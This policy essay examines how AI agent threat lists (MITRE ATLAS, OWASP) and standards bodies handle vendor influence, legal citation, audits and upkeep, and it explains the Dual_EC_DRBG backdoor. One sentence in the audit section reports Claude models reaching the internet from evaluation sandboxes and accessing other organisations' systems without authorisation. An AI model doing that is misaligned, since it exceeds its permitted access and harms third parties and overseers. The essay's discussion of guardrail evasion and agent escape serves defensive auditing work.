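A standards body can measure its dependence on a contributor by counting entries. Version 5.0.0 of MITRE's ATLAS data, released in autumn 2025, contains 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, or 112 in total. Zenity lists 14 that it worked on for that release, and all 14 appear among MITRE's additions. Zenity's share is therefore 12.5%, though other ways of counting give very different results.

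| What is counted | Zenity's entries | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn batch, techniques and sub-techniques | 14 | 112 | 12.5% |
| Autumn batch, techniques only | 7 | 66 | 10.6% |
| Autumn batch, sub-techniques only | 7 | 46 | 15.2% |
| Autumn batch and the 12 entries from March 2025 | 26 | 112 | 23.2% |
| Entries added in that release | 14 | 15 | 93.3% |

The last row matters most for readers interested in agents. ATLAS had no agent-focused entries before this batch, so a security team that used version 5.0.0 to plan tests of its agents relied heavily on one company's view of the subject. The 12.5% figure understates this reliance because most of the other entries concern AI systems in general.

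These shares don't show that the entries are wrong or biased, that MITRE accepted them unchanged, or that Zenity discovered the attacks. Zenity says its catalogue draws on other published work as well as its own research.

By May 2026 ATLAS had about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, and Zenity's 14 entries had fallen to 8.2% of the total. The share fell because MITRE added other entries, so the drop doesn't show that anyone had checked Zenity's. A better measure would be the proportion of a company's entries that someone outside the company has confirmed, but MITRE doesn't publish the information needed to calculate it.

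### Corporate influence on Europe's AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) examines JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people involved in the committee and interviewed more than ten people active in the field. It found 143 members.

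| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The LinkedIn search may also have over-represented consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work there, although the Observatory saw no reason to expect bias.

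National committees help decide how each country votes, and their published membership lists provide firmer evidence. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In Britain, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society.

Membership numbers alone don't show who has influence. One expert told the Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few people writing, one well-prepared company can have more influence than its share of seats suggests.

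The European Commission (2025) replied that several of its officials were following the work to keep the standards in line with the AI Act. It also conceded that industry had a majority, but a year later it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The committee task group that launched the survey in March 2025 is chaired by a trade union representative, so it had no obvious reason to understate industry's share. But the results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission gave neither exact figures nor a response rate.

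Both findings could be right, depending on how each study classified consultants. Corporations other than consultancies make up only 38% of the Observatory's sample, so industry has a majority only if consultancies are counted as part of it. If some consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, that could explain much of the difference. Settling the question requires finding out who pays the consultants.

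The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is better evidence of whether companies influence the text itself. A Microsoft employee edited both the standard and the matching item in JTC 21. One of the Observatory's anonymous sources said that large technology companies pushed for Europe to use the standard, and that the argument delayed work by more than a year. The Commission found the standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to an organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

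In that case, the Commission could compare the standard with a law and refuse the standard. No comparable law specifies what a threat entry must contain, so MITRE and NIST depend more on their own written tests.

The Observatory also took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's top court had required public access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision that November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards organisations to be more open.

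### The case of Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has had one serious failure with material from an outside party. In 2006 it published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption, taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict.

The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and keeps a secret number. At each step it does the following:

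1. It multiplies P by its current secret number. The result gives the next secret number, *t*.
2. It multiplies Q by *t* and outputs most of the result.

Someone who knows a number *d* for which P = dQ can predict the generator's later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each result, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities to reconstruct the point tQ. Multiplying that point by *d* gives tP, because d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP, and tP gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all later output.

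Whoever chose P and Q could have chosen them in a way that let them know *d*, and nobody else could tell from the values. Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007. In 2013 journalists reported, based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put a backdoor in the generator. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment that autumn, according to a timetable by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer.

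NIST then asked for an outside review. Seven experts, three of them from Google, Microsoft and Visa, wrote separate reports because US law on advisory committees barred them from issuing a joint one. Writing separately probably made their agreement more informative, although most of them had taken part in the same full-day meeting with NIST's staff. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summarised the main causes as too little expertise inside NIST and too much trust in the NSA, which led NIST to ignore security concerns in 2006.

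*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, drew on those reports. The committee recommended that NIST document its work more carefully and openly, use open competitions where appropriate, hire more technical staff and involve more outside experts. It also said NIST "must be in a position to assess" the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

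The following year NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes, its investments and how it worked with outsiders. It also removed the generator from the standard. NIST's later search for encryption that resists quantum computers followed the advice on competition. Outsiders submitted designs and attacked each other's in public, and one of the designs, SIKE, failed this way before it could become a standard.

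The NSA case resembles industry input in three ways. A standards body that knows less than its contributor can't judge the contribution properly, whether the contributor is an intelligence agency or a start-up. NIST heard objections and didn't act on them, and a standards body could do the same with comments on a threat list. Nobody outside the NSA could check where P and Q came from, and readers likewise can't see the evidence behind most of Zenity's ATLAS records.

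The comparison with the NSA fails because vendors' interests are less secret and the harm they can do is different. A vendor's interest is usually easy to find on its website, while the NSA had a secret interest in reading other people's messages. US law directs NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST can ignore any vendor. A description of an attack can mislead readers or waste their money, but it can't contain a hidden mathematical key, and readers can see and dispute all of it. The comparison is closer for a control that requires a vendor's detection software, since customers may not be able to inspect how it works.

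The case is also an argument for industry input, because Microsoft employees publicly exposed the weakness six years before NIST told people to stop using the generator.

### Testing the safeguards

A standards body can judge possible safeguards by whether they would have helped in earlier cases.

| Safeguard | Dual_EC_DRBG | One employer speaking through several countries in JTC 21 | Zenity's 14 ATLAS entries |
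|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing interests | Little, since NIST knew the NSA was involved | A lot | Some, since each record would show its origin |
| Recording reasons | A lot, if NIST had to answer each objection | Little | Some |
| Requiring a second source | Little, unless the source could check how the NSA chose P and Q | Some, if the body counts employers, not countries | A lot |
| Paying independent experts | A lot, if NIST listened to them | Some | Some |
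| Reproducing the result independently | Little, since the generator appeared to work normally | None | A lot |

Disclosure takes little effort, and OWASP already names its reviewers' employers. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and make consultants name their clients. The Commission answered that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would keep AI companies out. That is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but it doesn't apply to naming them. The Commission also said someone would have to assess how publishing members' names would affect CEN-CENELEC's business.

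CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rule is narrower than the Observatory's report suggests. The report quotes it as a ban on revealing other participants' identities or employers, but the full rule applies to people using information from meetings that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. However, the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so even the Commission can't look up who employs them.

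Recording the reasons for decisions would have helped most with Dual_EC_DRBG. If NIST had been required to answer critics publicly, it would have had to explain where the constants P and Q came from or admit that it didn't know. For a threat entry, a sentence or two on each serious objection is enough.

A rule requiring a second source works only if the two sources are independent: they should share no author, employer or experiment, and neither should rely on the other's evidence. Two lists that cite the same vendor's demonstration count as one source. However, if MITRE had required a second source in every case, it might have had to leave out the SesameOp technique until someone besides Microsoft reported a similar attack. A "single source" label would warn readers without delaying the entry.

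Paying independent experts can bring in people who would otherwise never take part, which disclosure can't do. A trade union representative told the Observatory that following the standards work is a full-time job. The European Disability Forum's deputy director also complained of financial barriers at a March 2026 hearing (summarised in EESC, 2026).

The EU gives four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. The money has had some effect, as the small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management, but none of the four has a vote.

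Faster procedures could make it harder for such groups to keep up. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the delayed AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). In a later position on changes to EU standards law, the consumer group ANEC warned that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

Paying people to review threat entries would cost much less than paying them to sit on committees for years. If two outside experts each spent two days on an entry at $1,500 a day, the review would cost $6,000, or $84,000 for all 14 of Zenity's entries. The standards body should choose and pay the reviewers itself, because an expert paid by the vendor has the same conflict of interest as the vendor.

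Independent reproduction is the strongest safeguard against false or exaggerated claims about an attack. A competitor of the vendor is a good choice to attempt it because it has little reason to support the vendor's claim. But reproducing an attack can't show whether an entry blames the wrong people or requires an expensive solution, or whether the list omits a more important threat.

A standards body with little money should start with disclosure, recorded reasons and single-source labels, which mostly take an editor's time. It can save paid reviews and reproduction for single-source entries that it plans to turn into requirements, because companies will have to spend money to comply even if the vendor was wrong.

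## Use in law, procurement and audits, and keeping the content current

A threat entry in a voluntary framework is not binding until a law, contract or auditor refers to it. After that, companies may have to spend money addressing the cited version, even if the working group has since corrected the entry.

### Five ways that voluntary text gains force

US agencies can make an outside document part of a regulation by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Pentagon's rules for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) do this with NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. The rules incorporate revision 2, from 2020, although NIST published revision 3 in May 2024. Under the Pentagon's timetable, CMMC's second phase began on 10 November 2026, with more contracts requiring a certificate from an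 outside assessor. A NIST overlay for AI agents could gain legal force in the same way, although SP 800-171 itself is not about agents.

Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the EU legal requirements it covers. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attacks that include data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. CEN-CENELEC has been drafting a standard on how to meet this requirement, prEN 18282, but companies that follow a draft do not get the legal presumption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

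Governments can also write security terms into their contracts. In Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. The section covers risks such as data poisoning and tampering, and Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026. The framework binds suppliers only once the Pentagon puts it into contract clauses.

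Some state laws give companies credit for following a NIST framework without requiring them to. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST published that profile in July 2024, before most of the industry's work on agents.

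An audit can make voluntary text binding in practice, because customers may refuse to buy from a supplier without an audit report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, the company behind the AI agent certification AIUC-1. The offering combines that certification with SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a service provider's controls, and includes new tests of the agents every quarter.

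### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results.

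The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
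| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors normally measure a company against written criteria. If each company writes its own criteria, the one with the least demanding standards could get the most favorable report.

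Desai also points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work, but her argument is still a good one. A company could say it had kept its promise even if its auditor had helped design the controls being audited or had agreed to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

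The commitments could later become law. Mascellino reports that the accord allows for this possibility, and the U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has a subtitle on independent verification.

### Which threat content an auditor could apply

The accord's internal controls have to cover a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Neither report mentions a threat list for auditors to use, so they will have to choose one.

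| Content | What an auditor could do with it | What the auditor would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 for agents | Check that the company has considered each threat, especially Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) and Rogue Agents (ASI10) | A test and a pass mark for each entry |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Choose attacks for a red team, such as an agent's escape from its isolated environment | Cases in which a model causes harm without an attacker |
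| NIST's SP 800-53 | Check access limits, logs and network boundaries | Settings for agents, since NIST has published no overlay text for them |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Repeat technical tests of agents every quarter | Evidence that tests designed for agents also suit models still in training |

SP 800-53 is the best starting point because its controls are already written so that an assessor can check them. For example, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. An auditor could put a model in such an environment, give it tasks that give it a reason to go online, and check that the network blocks every attempt and the logs record it.

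ATLAS is less suitable for this problem, which can arise without an attacker. It is more useful for testing whether an outsider can hijack a company's agents. OWASP's list can help an auditor notice subjects a company has left out, but "compliant with the OWASP Top 10" would mean little because the list has no requirements. None of these sources is a guide to biological or chemical risks, so an audit based only on agent threats would cover just part of the accord.

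Audit reports should name the exact version of whatever material the auditors used. The same claim that a company tested its agents "against ATLAS" could refer to a very different set of attacks a few months later.

### Fixed laws and changing lists

Lawmakers usually want a fixed text, so that companies know their duties and courts can tell what applied on a given day. Threat lists, however, are most useful when their editors keep updating them.

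A dated reference covers only the edition it names. US federal rules require regulations that incorporate a document by reference to specify the edition, which is why CMMC still uses revision 2 of SP 800-171. The Pentagon would have to amend its regulation to adopt revision 3.

An undated reference means whichever edition is newest, which can cause problems. For example, an older Pentagon contract clause required contractors to follow the version of SP 800-171 in effect when the Pentagon invited bids. Left unchanged, the clause would have applied revision 3 to new contracts as soon as NIST published it, before assessors and contractors were ready. Twelve days before publication, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to specify revision 2.

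Texas also uses an undated reference, to "the most recent version" of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what earns protection in Texas without a vote by Texas lawmakers. The federal change of terminology complicates this, because the Texas act gives the profile's full title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence". If NIST replaces that profile with one for "super intelligence", a company may have to argue in court that the new document is a version of the old one.

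Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives companies a legal defence if their security programme follows a recognised framework. When a new revision of the framework comes out, companies have a year to comply with it.

Another option is to set out the duty in a core text and keep the list in an annex that a named body can change. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used this design in a 2021 directive, which ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every software flaw in a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using. CISA adds new flaws as it learns of them, provided each has an identifier, evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy.

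| Type of reference | When the source changes | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | Nothing changes until someone amends the law or contract | Everyone knows the text | Companies prove that they resist old attacks |
| Undated | The new edition applies, sometimes at once | The text stays current | An outside group can change legal duties without notice |
| Fixed core with a changing annex | The annex's owner decides whether and when to update it | New threats can enter quickly under known rules | The owner may add too much or stop updating |

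For threats to agents, the last design is usually best. The core could require a company to test each agent against every applicable technique in the annex and keep the results. The annex would list ATLAS techniques by number and version. The annex's owner could add a technique after 60 days' notice, but only if MITRE rates it "Demonstrated" or "Realized". Each addition would then require one more test, while requiring a costly new safeguard would still take a change to the core.

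CISA had an easier task than most regulators because its directive applies only to federal agencies. A US regulator that wants to bind private companies may have to invite public comment on each change to the annex, which could take much longer than 60 days. A buyer and supplier can agree in their contract to faster changes.

### Free access to text with legal force

People who must follow a rule, or who rely on it for protection, should be able to read it. Standards organisations that sell their documents have long resisted free access because sales help pay for their work.

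The EU Court of Justice ruled on this conflict on 5 March 2024. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards organisations' copyright, and the EU's lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

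The Court ruled on a request for documents held by an EU institution. It didn't abolish copyright in standards or order the standards organisations to put them all online, so the judgment doesn't give a standards body permission to copy another organisation's text.

In 2023, a US federal appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that federal rules had incorporated by reference, because its non-commercial posting was fair use, an exception to copyright.

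OWASP, MITRE and NIST publish their main texts on agents for free, which gives those texts an advantage as sources for law. That advantage can be lost if the material moves into a document that is sold. For example, OWASP's AI Exchange can stay free while ISO sells a standard the project helped to write. A regulator that needs only a list of threats could cite the free source directly, or ask for a free annex before citing the paid standard.

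### How quickly a mapping falls behind

ATLAS reportedly grew from 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 to 84 in version 5.4.0. If MITRE removed none, the share of the newer list that a mapping to the older version misses is:

(84 − 66) / 84 = 18 / 84 = 21%

The arithmetic is correct, and MITRE confirms the figure of 66, but the 84 probably belongs to version 5.1.0, from November 2025, as Vectra AI reports. AI Era attributes the 84 to version 5.4.0 but warns that its counts come mainly from Vectra AI. The mapping was therefore 21% behind by November 2025, and later additions had probably widened the gap by version 5.4.0.

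By May 2026 the total was 101, according to AICSR's copy of MITRE's data file. The result changes little if the calculation includes sub-techniques.

| Release compared with version 5.0.0 | Techniques missed | Techniques and sub-techniques missed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 18 of 84 (21%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 35 of 101 (35%) | About 58 of 170 (34%) |

These figures are minimums because they are based on the assumption that MITRE removed no techniques. If it had merged two of the original 66 techniques into new ones by November, the old mapping would match only 64 of the 84 and miss 20, or 24%. It would also contain two technique numbers that no longer refer to current techniques.

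A mapping that misses 35% of the techniques may miss less than 35% of the risk, because a company may already test for the additions that came from ATT&CK. But MITRE was adding agent techniques during these months, so some of the missing entries will probably matter to a company that runs agents.

From version 5.0.0 to the May release, ATLAS gained about four techniques a month. If that continued, a mapping to the May version would miss roughly 11% of the list after three months and 34% after a year. Growth is uneven, though, and the total seems to have barely changed between May and July. An editor who checks each monthly release will catch a burst of additions that a yearly review would miss for months.

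### NIST's case for continuous monitoring

Even a current list covers only recorded attacks. In June 2026, NIST argued that organisations should stop treating AI security as a job they can finish. It based this on a proof about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from obeying harmful prompts. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May (Vassilev 2026, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*).

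The preprint, Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Its main argument has four steps:

1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because an attacker can always lengthen a harmful prompt with harmless text.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
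3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A search program could then go through all the prompts and possible proofs until it found a verified one, and output that prompt.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number for its other instructions. When *n* is large, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program so short can output. This is a contradiction.

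Therefore, no checker can verify every true statement of this kind. Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it, and NIST presents this as the main result.

The four steps don't establish that conclusion. The unverifiable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. The preprint even defines the prompts in question as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but nothing would evade it, so the conclusion can't hold for every policy. A proof about useful filters would also have to show that no filter can let ordinary requests through while stopping all harmful ones.

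The preprint has a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so someone could in principle list and judge them all, but Vassilev notes that there are far too many to do this in practice.

NIST's practical advice is sound even without the proof, because its earlier hijacking tests had already shown that persistent attackers get through. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to guardrails, and planning for "when, not if" an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

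The argument is about defences in a running system, not the upkeep of threat lists, but it affects how a standards body should write requirements. A certificate that guardrails passed a test should have an expiry date and name the attacks used in the test. The requirements should also cover what an agent can damage after an attack succeeds and how quickly the company can undo it, since limiting and reversing damage still helps when the threat list is incomplete.

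### Maintaining and retiring entries

Maintenance is easier if the body records what it will need when it first uses an entry. A record for the mapping of OWASP's memory poisoning entry (ASI06) might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative record |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named editor, with a named deputy |
| The body's own identifier | AGENT-017, which it will never give to another entry |
| Sources | OWASP's December 2025 list; ATLAS, July 2026 data |
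| Status | Active |
| Last checked | The date, and the release that the editor compared |
| Immediate review | A change to a mapped item, a serious incident, or a test that contradicts the entry |
| Routine review | Every 12 months |
| If a source stops | Use the archived copy and decide within 90 days whether to maintain the text |

The owner should be a person, since a committee may not notice a change until its next meeting. A script can do much of the checking by comparing each month's ATLAS data file with the last and reporting changes to the techniques in the mapping. The editor then has to read only a few records. For example, if MITRE raised memory poisoning from "Demonstrated" to "Realized", the script would flag it the same day.

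Standards bodies need to respond to incidents before the next routine review. When attackers began to exploit the open-source agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) mapped their behaviour to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that the attacks relied on. A standards body with few staff could respond on a smaller scale by checking whether its existing entries cover each chokepoint technique.

Stable identifiers help only if their meanings are stable too. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The security company SCYTHE warned customers that every detection rule, report and coverage map that referred to the old tactic had to point to one of the new ones. Stealth kept the old tactic's number, TA0005, so software that looks up that number will show no error, even though the tactic it finds now has a narrower meaning. A body that splits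 an entry should give both parts new numbers and retire the old one.

MITRE handled other parts of the change well. It explained the split a month before the release and provided guidance on moving to the new tactics. It also published a machine-readable changelog, as it does with each ATT&CK release.

ATT&CK also has separate labels for different kinds of retired entries. A revoked entry links to its replacement, a deprecated entry has no replacement but remains available, and a deleted entry is gone from the data. Standards bodies should almost never delete an entry, because old contracts and audit reports may still refer to it and because they may later want to restore it. In October 2026 MITRE restored a technique for attacks on mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022.

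Retiring an entry doesn't remove it from a law that cites a specific dated edition. The standards body should therefore notify any regulators and large buyers it knows are using the entry, and keep the old edition online with a notice explaining what changed.

### When the source stops

The CVE list nearly lost its funding in April 2025. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that vendors, security tools and government agencies can all refer to the same flaw. MITRE has run the list since 1999, funded by the US government. On 15 April, MITRE warned the CVE board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months.

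MITRE had said that old records would stay available on GitHub, so users would not have lost the existing list. The greater danger was that nobody would coordinate new CVE numbers. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws accepts only flaws with a CVE number, so a gap in the CVE programme could have delayed a legal duty tied to the catalogue.

The scare also showed how hard it is to arrange a replacement quickly. Some board members announced a CVE Foundation to take over the list, while European organisations promoted their own systems. Having more systems reduces dependence on one funder, but if each gives the same flaw a different number, users have to match the numbers again.

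ATLAS and OWASP's lists carry a similar risk. MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK, but the council's advice can't replace funding. OWASP's project depends on volunteers and sponsors, who could lose interest or move on to a newer list.

A standards body can prepare for a source ending by saving a copy of each release it uses, under a licence that lets it keep updating the text. The usual licences for ATLAS and OWASP's lists allow this, each with its own conditions. The body should also agree with other major users on who would then assign new numbers. It can test the plan by having an editor add one new threat using only the saved files.
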